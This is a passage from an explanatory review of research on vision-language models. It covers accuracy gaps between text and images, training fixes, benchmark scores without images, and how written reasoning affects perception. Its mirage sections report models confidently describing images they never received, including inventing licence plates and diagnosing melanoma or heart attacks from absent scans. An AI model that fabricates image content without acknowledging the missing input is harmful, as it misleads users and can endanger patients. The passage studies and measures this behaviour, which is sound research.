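By contrast, Lau and colleagues found a gap between text and images that shorter reasoning can't explain. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 949 tokens when given text and 985 when given images, but scored 4.6 points lower with images. The other three models also wrote replies of similar length for both versions.

Lau and colleagues typed an instruction to reason through each problem step by step. Sun and colleagues told models to put only the final answer inside answer tags, and to respond to multiple-choice questions with just a letter. The tag instruction still let models show their work before the tags. Qwen3-VL-8B usually did so when a GSM8K problem was typed, but not when it was an image.

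An additional experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that this difference explains most of the disagreement. When they added "Please think step-by-step" to the GSM8K images, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 87.0%, which closed 56 of the 63 points between image and text. The remaining gap of 6.6 points is close to the 4.6 points Lau and colleagues found for the same model, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and the runs with the added words also differed in other settings.

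So both groups may be right about their own experiments. Without a clear request for reasoning, some models don't reason through a problem when it is shown as an image, which can create a very large gap between the text and image versions. When they reason at length on both versions, a smaller gap often remains that the length of the reasoning can't explain.

A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning can also lower text scores. With Sun and colleagues' prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 19.5% of GSM8K problems from text and 24.8% from images. When van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on GSM-Symbolic, which has similar problems, the same model solved 84.4% from text and 82.1% from images. But asking for reasoning doesn't always close the gap between text and image scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% from text and 50.5% from images in the same tests.

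Even in Sun and colleagues' own results, InternVL3-8B doesn't fit the length explanation. Its replies on GSM8K averaged 131 words when the questions were given as text and 142 when they were given as images, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 42.5%. Asking it to think step by step raised its image score to 70.6%, although its replies had already been long. Perhaps it had used many of those words to copy out the question, as it often did on MMLU.

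Even the position of the instruction can matter. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of GSM8K problems when the instruction was in the image with the problem, but only 4.5% when it was typed. The model could evidently read the problems, so this difference doesn't measure its ability to read images or do arithmetic. A fair test needs to ask for reasoning explicitly in every version, check that the model reasons, and try more than one position for the instruction.

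### What training can fix

If models can already solve these problems from text, a small amount of training might teach them to do the same from images. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own reasoning traces for about 7,000 typed GSM8K problems and kept those with correct answers. They trained the model to produce the same traces from images of the problems. On new GSM8K problems, its image score rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its text score stayed about the same, at 94.1%. Its average reply to an image grew from 4 words to 110.

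The researchers changed only the language model, so the unchanged vision encoder must already have been passing on enough information to solve nearly all the problems. Keeping traces with wrong answers made little difference, which suggests that the model mainly learned to show its work. That fits the earlier finding that the prompt recovered most of the loss without any training.

However, the part of the model that training changes may not be the part that caused the problem. When Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, the image score still rose to 85.3%. Evidently, changing either part can make the model start reasoning at length.

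Lau and colleagues aimed their training method, TIGER, at the smaller gap that remains when models already reason at length. They gave each model typed and image versions of mathematics problems and kept the problems it solved only from text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this left 3,401 problems. During training, the model wrote eight solutions to the image version of each problem, and the method reinforced the higher-scoring ones. The score depended mostly on whether the final answer was correct and slightly on whether the format was.

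Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. It transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly both before and after, but its wrong answers on those problems fell from 133 to 77. Better transcription therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

Much of the improvement may have been general progress in mathematics. When Lau and colleagues trained the same model on typed versions of the same problems, its image score rose by 8.4 points to 79.3%, compared with a rise of 11.5 points to 82.4% after training on images. The 82.4% is higher than the model's text score before training, but this doesn't show that the gap has closed, because training probably raised the text score too. The benefit of training on typed problems also varied between models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it added only 0.2 points on the MATH-500 images, while training on images added 6.5.

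MathVerse, the benchmark that moves information between the text and the figure, provides better evidence for an effect specific to images. When the whole question was inside the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 36.9% to 59.0% after training on images, but only to 39.2% after training on typed problems. On the version with the most typed information, training on images raised its score by only 7.1 points.

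Lau and colleagues also copied the trained model's internal states for the image into the untrained model, which raised its MATH-500 image score from 70.9% to 75.2%. The result suggests that part of the gap comes from how the model represents the words in an image, even when it can transcribe them correctly. Overly brief answers wouldn't explain this, because the untrained model was already writing long replies.

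These remedies mostly concern images of text, and they don't work equally well on other images. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ChartQAPro, a benchmark of complex charts, only from 41.4% to 42.3%. Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures, which models had trouble recognizing. The average gap grew from 13.5 points with one picture to about 20 with more, and none of the prompting strategies they tried reduced it.

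## How much of the score survives when the image is taken away?

A model that correctly answers a question about an image may have got the answer from the wording of the question, the answer options or its training data instead of the image. A detailed description of the image in the trace doesn't show that the model used it, because models write such descriptions even when they receive no image. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the images and count how many the model still answers correctly. On several well-known benchmarks, models score far above chance without the images.

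### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a reply that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, the model adds false details to a real input. To measure how often mirages occur, they built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent each question without an image and did not mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies. A reply counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

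The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Benchmark prompts commonly include an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and when the researchers added one, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. With no image, Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each named structures that supported its answer. Similarly, a model that never received the shop's chart could write that the 2024 bar reaches 40.

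A model can invent a serious illness when it has no image to look at. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose an image that they said was attached but wasn't, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model diagnosed disease much more often than it reported normal findings, and its most frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

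*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge with the same instructions against human labels. The judge agreed closely with people when the image was blank, but when the model had received the wrong image, it counted as mirages many replies that people did not. Over the whole sample, the judge put the mirage rate at 49.0%, compared with 24.6% from the human labels. The Phantom-0 rates are probably less affected, because those questions came with no image.

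Newer models behave similarly. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on questions asked once with the right image and three times with a wrong or blank one. It reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. These understate the problem because the total includes the questions with the right image, which makes 75% the highest possible rate. Among questions with a wrong or blank image, the rates were 76% to 100%.

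Ahmed and colleagues trace this behavior to training. In their analysis, the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by an amount equal to

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image V. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference between the two is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training examples also come with the right image, so the model never learns to decline to answer when the image is missing.

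Their experiments fit the second part of this account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 44.7% of wrong or blank images. Further training on questions with the right images raised this to 96.4%. Adding examples that trained the model to decline when the image was wrong or blank cut it to 6.1%, but the model also failed to answer 22.2% of questions with the right image, up from 1.6%.

### Scores without images

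A model that describes an image it wasn't given can still answer the question correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks, using the same prompts with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

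Models can answer many image questions from language alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes efforts going back to 2017 to rebalance question sets for this reason. The problem persists in popular benchmarks. In tests for *MMGist* (2026), five recent models averaged 66.7% without images on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

Asadi and colleagues divide accuracy without images by accuracy with them. If a model scores 50% without images and 65% with them, the ratio is 50 ÷ 65, or 77%. But on questions with four options, guessing alone would give 25%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score from both numbers:

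(image-free accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

In this example, the result is (50 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25), or 62.5%. The chance score is zero for open-ended questions, so the correction changes nothing there.

The correction can change the ratios substantially. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The uncorrected ratios were 83% and 85%. After correction they were 27% and 66%, so the model's score depended on the images much more in BLINK than in MathVerse.

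Asadi and colleagues did not correct their reported averages for chance. This matters most for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark from which they used only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would score about 50% without them, a ratio of 71%. The published counts allow a correction for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert medical questions with five options each.

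| Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio corrected for 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

All three models did much better than chance without images, so the central finding still holds after the correction. But the paper states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Gemini 3 Pro also kept a much smaller share of its score without images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

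The benefit of images also depends on the models and settings. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five other models on 500 MedXpertQA-MM questions, images raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points. They limited most replies to 128 tokens, which may have been too few for the models to reason about the images. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, images added 77.3 points.

In some newer tests, the text alone gives a model little help in guessing the answer. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

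### How the text gives answers away

To find out how much a benchmark's wording can reveal, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of its public training questions and answers, without the X-rays. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had been released about nine months before ReXVQA. On held-out questions, it outscored all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

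In response to the chest X-ray result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that "something is deeply wrong". The result is strong evidence of a flaw in the benchmark, because the answers must follow patterns that a model can learn from the questions. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and a model without that training may not have learned the patterns.

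A common way to find questions that don't need an image is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that its makers had already filtered to remove those solvable from text, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

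They suggest that a model reasons differently when it behaves as if an image were present, and so picks up cues that it misses when guessing. They didn't test this directly, and the comparison covers only one model and one wording of the instruction. Whatever the explanation, a test that asks models to guess can underestimate how many questions they can answer without images, so it should also include the original prompt with only the image removed.

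### Being able to guess doesn't mean ignoring the image

A high image-free score shows that a model could have answered many questions without the image, but not how it answers them when it has the image. Suppose a question about the shop's chart offers 5%, 25%, 60% and 300% as possible increases in sales. Without the chart, a model might pick the correct answer, 25%, because it is the most plausible. The question would then count toward the image-free score, even if the model reads both bars and calculates the increase when it has the chart.

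The ratio, like a comparison of overall text and image scores, doesn't show which questions the model got right. If the model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without images and 65 with them, the images may have changed many more than 15 answers.

Ye and colleagues showed that a model can learn from text alone and still need images at test time for most of its improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with every figure replaced by a plain gray canvas. When they tested it with the real figures, its accuracy was 12.5 points above the original 17.5%, about half the gain from training with the figures. Without images at test time, the gain was only 3.2 points.

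### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean up existing benchmarks, called B-Clean. It has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, then remove the questions it can answer too.
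4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied the procedure, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA (a microscopy benchmark), 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

Many of these losses could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a five-option benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Ahmed and colleagues make the same objection with data from five models. The rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from random guessing. It flagged only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where lucky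 guesses are rare, so that figure is better evidence of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

Asking each question several times would help separate lucky guesses from knowledge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra had three attempts at each task without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts.

The questions left after filtering are also an unusual sample. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the cleaned version, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points models to a wrong answer. If GPT-5.1 still relies partly on the wording when it has the image, it will repeat those mistakes. A low score on the cleaned version therefore doesn't measure how well a model sees.

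Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, and take this as a sign that guessing had distorted the original rankings. But the differences in score were small. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models were only 0.4 points apart before the cleaning.

The result also depends on which models are used in the filtering. Adding a model can only remove more questions, and if it does, every model needs a new score. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, not as an absolute measure.

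### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Another test keeps the question but changes the image. If someone redraws the shop's 2025 bar at 60 instead of 50, the correct increase becomes 50% instead of 25%. A model that ignores the chart can't tell the two versions apart, so it can get both right only by chance.

*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to questions from two existing benchmarks. Models solved each problem and marked the visual details they relied on. Gemini 2.5 Pro then suggested changing one of these details so that a different option would be correct, and another model checked the suggestion. GPT-Image-1 edited the picture, and people checked that the new image was coherent and that its correct answer was among the original options.

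The result was 664 question pairs, according to the paper's breakdown by category, although its text gives 644. The table shows accuracy for five of the models, along with the smallest share of pairs each could have answered correctly in both versions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11.0% of the original questions and 17.2% of the edited ones wrong, so it answered both versions correctly in at least 71.8% of the pairs.

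| Model | Original images | Edited images | Both right, at least | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 75.6% | 57.1% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6% | 72.9% | 48.5% | 73% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3% | 60.4% | 38.7% | 81% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3% | 66.6% | 33.9% | 77% |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the drop in accuracy, but the table is also good evidence that these models used the images. A model working from the text alone could not have answered so many pairs correctly. This is consistent with the high image-free scores, because a model that can often guess the answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. The two studies also used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

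The last column covers questions that a model got right before the edit and wrong after it. On most of them, the model repeated its old answer. With four options, a random wrong answer would match the old one only a third of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be recalling questions from their training data or following familiar patterns.

A model may also keep its answer because it fails to detect the edit to the image. On 91 extra questions that asked models to pick out the correct descriptions of edited details, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.8% and GPT-4o scored 36.3%. The edits can also make a question easier or harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13.0 points on everyday questions but gained 2.9 on those about text in images. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, which tests models on altered versions of classic optical illusions, likewise traces unchanged answers to several causes.

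Ye and colleagues avoid editing errors by generating their images with a program. Each pair of images shows labeled points on a grid, and a point's position differs between the two. A model gets credit only if it reads the position correctly both times, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions but scored zero on these pairs. However, reading coordinates is a perception task and requires little reasoning.

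### Looking for mirages inside the model

Tests with removed or edited images are weak evidence of whether a model used the image for a particular answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input.

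Training a probe requires labeled examples, and nobody can directly observe whether a model used an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore ran each question with and without the image. They labeled the reply to the image version mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer or was unsure. They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous. To keep the probe from just learning the topic of a question, they also reworded each question four times and looked for rewordings that changed the label.

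On these matched examples from three benchmarks, a simple probe on the model's activations classified 72.2% of replies correctly for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 64.9% and 52.2%, so the activations contain some extra information, but not enough to judge individual answers reliably.

The probe's accuracy rose to 91.8% and 77.4% when it used the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the labels came from comparing the replies in the same two runs, so the probe may partly be detecting how much the replies differ. The labels also have the same weakness as image-free scores, because a model that reads 25% from the shop's chart and guesses 25% without it, in similar words, would get a mirage-like label even though it used the chart.

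Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from patterns in the text, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If so, rewriting questions to remove textual clues would prevent only the first kind. They point out that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the mirage-like replies were to questions that seemed impossible to answer without the image, compared with only about half on the other two benchmarks.

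However, training probes only on questions of that type from the other two benchmarks didn't improve accuracy. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis because they didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

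## When does written reasoning help with images, and when does it hurt?

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers usually helps with image problems that take several steps, such as mathematics, but it can lower accuracy when the answer depends mainly on seeing something correctly. The losses are clearest in open models, and most recent models do better overall with reasoning.

### Twelve tasks, answered directly and after reasoning

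Jin and colleagues gave 14 general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 the same image questions with two kinds of prompt. In one they told the model to give only the answer, and in the other they told it to write out its reasoning first. The questions came from six perception tasks and six reasoning tasks, each with 200 to 600 questions. The table gives the average change in score on six of the tasks.

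| Task | Type | Questions | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object | Perception | 300 | −4.6 points |
| Questions that need general knowledge | Perception | 200 | −3.3 |
| Counting objects | Perception | 200 | −4.8 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 200 | +6.1 |
| Science | Reasoning | 200 | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | Reasoning | 200 | +4.9 |

Researchers call the first task visual grounding, which is different from the grounding of a reasoning step. On an earlier benchmark, MME-CoT, reasoning also lowered performance on perception tasks. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to gain from reasoning, while smaller ones often gained little or lost accuracy.

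These changes are small. A loss of 4.8 points on 200 counting questions is about ten questions per model, and each model answered each question only once, with settings that make answers vary between runs. The averages over 14 models are more reliable than any single model's result, but all the models answered the same small sample of questions.

Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when a model can describe what it sees in words and then reason from the description. When given several images, for example, models tended to describe each one and then compare the descriptions. But listing objects doesn't help a model count them if the list is incomplete. When shown a picture of nine items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven and answered 7.

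Models show a similar loss on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that asking for reasoning lowered scores by about 3 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.7% with direct answers and 59.7% with reasoning. Seven of eight reasoning models that other researchers had trained from it also scored below 62.7%.

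Reasoning also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse at recognizing that an image contained no information. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain gray one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". The model chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but 43.4% after reasoning. One of the eight reasoning models, ViGoRL, gave coordinates for a cave in the gray image.

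### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Many newer models let users switch built-in reasoning on or off. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings for 25 models on 2,415 image questions. All but one, the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B, were more accurate with reasoning on. The last column below gives the share of replies in which the model wrote out draft working even with reasoning off.

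| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Visible working when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | 67.7% | 18.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.1% | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 25.2% | 23.1% | 32.2% |

The researchers chose questions for the test partly because models had answered them poorly with reasoning off, which probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. But models such as Kimi-K2.6 often reasoned even when the setting was off, which would hide some of the benefit. GPT-5.5 almost never did this, and it gained the most from reasoning of the 25 models.

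Wang and colleagues don't give accuracy separately for perception and reasoning questions. Overall, GPT-5.5 gained about 379 correct answers. The benchmark has only 655 questions on knowledge and reasoning, so accuracy on those would have had to rise by 58 points to account for the whole gain. GPT-5.5 therefore probably improved on some of the perception, document or chart questions too.

The benefit of written reasoning is less clear on spatial questions. Kancheti and colleagues found that asking five OpenAI models to reason, rather than answer directly, changed their scores by at most 1.2 points; some scores rose and others fell. GPT-5 scored 69.7% when asked for a direct answer and 69.0% when asked to reason. But GPT-5 can also reason before its visible reply, so it may have done so even when asked for a direct answer.

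Reasoning still lowers the accuracy of some recent open models on particular tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) presents BedBench, a set of tasks about computer-generated objects and scenes, most of them built from blocks. For 12 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 13.9 points on counting the colors in an object but lowered it on counting the blocks.

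Giving Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B more room to reason widened the contrast between colors and blocks. Their mean accuracy on colors rose from 49.0% without reasoning to 59.2% with up to 2,048 tokens, then leveled off. On blocks, it fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% with up to 4,096 tokens. A model can list colors one by one as it finds them, but to count blocks it has to work out how two views of the object fit together. In one long trace, the model kept reconsidering how to align the views. The reasoning prompts also told models how to break down each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

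### Splitting a problem into seeing and calculating

Jin and colleagues broke mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions to find out which part of a problem gives models the most trouble. For the shop's chart, a visual question might ask which value the 2025 bar reaches, and a textual one might ask for the percentage increase from 40 to 50. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote three questions of each kind per problem, and GPT-4.1 filtered them. A manual check of 400 questions found that 93.0% of the mathematics questions and 88.5% of the logic questions were sound.

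Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions than on the textual ones. Across models, visual scores also correlated more strongly than textual scores with scores on the original problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning is the main bottleneck.

The 20 points don't isolate the difference between seeing and reasoning, because the visual questions require both, while many of the textual ones cover only a final calculation, which may be easier. If most models did well on the textual questions, their scores would vary little and could not correlate strongly with anything. The published instructions for filtering the textual questions also require that each one need the image, although these questions were meant to be answerable without it. That may be a copying error in the paper.

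The errors suggest that models fail for different reasons on different tasks. Jin and colleagues classified wrong answers by hand and found that more than 80% of those on logic puzzles came from faulty reasoning about the image rather than misreading it. On BedBench, however, 42 of 44 traces with wrong answers contained a visual misreading, which models often carried through the rest of the trace.

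### Does longer reasoning cause more false claims?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight existing reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five sets of perception questions that test for hallucinations. To test whether longer reasoning was the cause, Liu and colleagues also varied how much five reasoning models wrote.

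They varied the length of a model's reasoning by limiting the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, or changing its internal states directly. For the last method, they averaged the model's internal states over long traces and over short ones, and subtracted the short-trace average from the long-trace average to get *d*. They then added α*d* to each state, using a positive α to lengthen the reasoning and a negative α to shorten it.

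As the written reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. The best length was greater for mathematics questions than for perception questions, but accuracy on both fell when the researchers left the reasoning part of the reply empty. Changing a model's internal states could itself disrupt the model, but the researchers report a similar pattern with the other methods. All the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so others may behave differently.

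Because the best length differs by task, Liu and colleagues propose a score that combines results at several lengths. They rescale reasoning accuracy *R* and perception accuracy *H* to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by *R*, and compute the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ − *R*ᵢ) × (*H*ᵢ + *H*ᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2

Suppose three lengths give *R* values of 0, 0.6 and 1, and *H* values of 1, 0.8 and 0. The RH-AUC is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. A high RH-AUC means that perception holds up as reasoning improves, not that the model is accurate. ThinkLite-VL-7B scored higher than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% vs. 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% vs. 48.9%) but had a lower RH-AUC (0.52 vs. 0.54).

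Comparisons that don't control reply length are weaker evidence. In *ThinkWise* (2026), two models wrote replies 3 to 8 times longer than the paper's own model did and had lower average accuracy, but the models also differed in training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model's wrong replies were generally longer than its right ones, but hard questions can cause both long replies and errors.

### How often models recheck the image

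A model that misreads an image could still recover by looking again. Jin and colleagues counted how often models appeared to do so. They divided each trace into ten segments with equal numbers of tokens, and GPT-4.1 marked whether each segment contained visual rechecking, such as "Let me double-check the image", or verbal rechecking, such as "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong".

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin and colleagues found that verbal rechecking became more common toward the middle of the reasoning trace and then declined, while visual rechecking declined from the start. Reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview did more of both than general models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

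The count of visual rechecking is less reliable than it seems, because the instructions to GPT-4.1 also covered plain descriptions, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". A model that describes a chart and then calculates would therefore show a decline in the count even if it never rechecked anything. A decline may also be harmless, because a model that has read both bars correctly doesn't need the chart to divide 10 by 40.

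In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues hid essential details of the images behind mosaics. Models did more rechecking of both kinds, but they often answered anyway, even after expressing doubt about the image. In a single example with a newer kind of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the hidden area, found too little detail and declined to answer.

### Falling attention to the image

A common explanation for these failures is that models attend less to the image as they write. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each new token draws on earlier tokens. Jin and colleagues plotted these weights for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and three Qwen3 models. As the traces grew, the weights shifted from the image to the reasoning text. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model attended less to images than a general one did, and even less when they lengthened its reasoning.

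Some of this decline occurs because the weights in each attention calculation add up to 1, so image tokens have to share them with a growing number of text tokens. Suppose the shop's chart takes 300 tokens and the question takes 50. Even if every token always received equal weight, the chart's share of the attention would fall from 86% at the start of the trace to 29% after 700 tokens of reasoning.

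Low attention to the image also doesn't mean the model has lost the information. Once the model has written that the 2025 bar reaches 50, it can take the number from its own text. To show that falling attention causes errors, researchers have to change the model's access to the image and see whether its answers improve.

*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that models' attention to the image did not recover when they wrote that they were reconsidering. It did recover in a model that the researchers had rewarded for attending to the image, so training can change attention. But the result doesn't establish that the extra attention improves answers, because the same training also inserted reflection into the written reasoning.

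### Answers that follow the text instead of the image

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the cause. It tested eight open models on questions about depth and position with two possible answers. Written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of the models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Without one set of images in which the nearer shape was always drawn larger, written reasoning lowered accuracy in three models and raised it in one.

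Zhang then tested other explanations. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length left accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering, so length alone wasn't the problem. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, which suggests the model hadn't simply lost access to the image. These traces had at most 512 tokens, so much longer ones might behave differently.

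What mattered was what the model had written. Zhang made pairs of images in which the same two shapes overlapped in opposite order, so that the correct answer to the same question changed. The effect of the image is the difference between two probabilities:

P(answer correct for the first image | first image shown) − P(same answer | second image shown)

On a scale from 0 for a model that ignores the image to 100 for one that always follows it, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3 points when it answered directly. Zhang then gave it the reasoning it had written for the first image, without the concluding sentence, and switched the images. Its score fell to 8.4 points. The model mostly answered from its written statement of which shape was in front, even when the new image contradicted it.

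The written statement therefore needs to be accurate. Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which open models were right when they answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57%, the reasoning ended with a false statement about which shape was in front. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model chose the wrong option, often because the question asked which shape was behind instead of which was in front.

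The same mechanism explains why reasoning sometimes helps. When answering directly, four models relied heavily on a shortcut, treating whichever shape was lower in the picture as closer. Written reasoning reduced reliance on this shortcut in all 13 open models tested for it. On images where height did not indicate depth, three of the four models became more accurate, by 3.5 to 4.8 points.

Other evidence also suggests that accurate reasoning does little harm. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), the rates of false claims in the reasoning and in the answers had a correlation above 0.96. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that reasoning without false claims almost always led to answers without them, even though the reasoning models gave less attention to images than the models they were built from. Both findings could arise because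 easy images produce accurate reasoning and accurate answers, but Zhang's edits provide more direct evidence. Correcting the first written claim raised accuracy above that of direct answers in five of six models, by 14.3 to 34.9 points.

Written reasoning did not lower the accuracy of the six leading closed models that Zhang tested. When Zhang switched the image to one that contradicted what the models had correctly written about the first, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered from their earlier text, as the open models had. Zhang ran Qwen, DeepSeek and HY4 with built-in reasoning off, while Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering, so the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the models themselves.

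## How are the steps of a reasoning trace scored?

A false statement in a reasoning trace can lead a model to the wrong answer, so researchers want to know which steps are wrong and why. The three main methods are to compare the trace with a correct solution, to check it against criteria written for that question, and to check its statements about an image against the image itself. A judge model usually grades the trace. These methods measure different qualities, so a trace can score well on one and badly on another.

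### Comparing a trace with a correct solution

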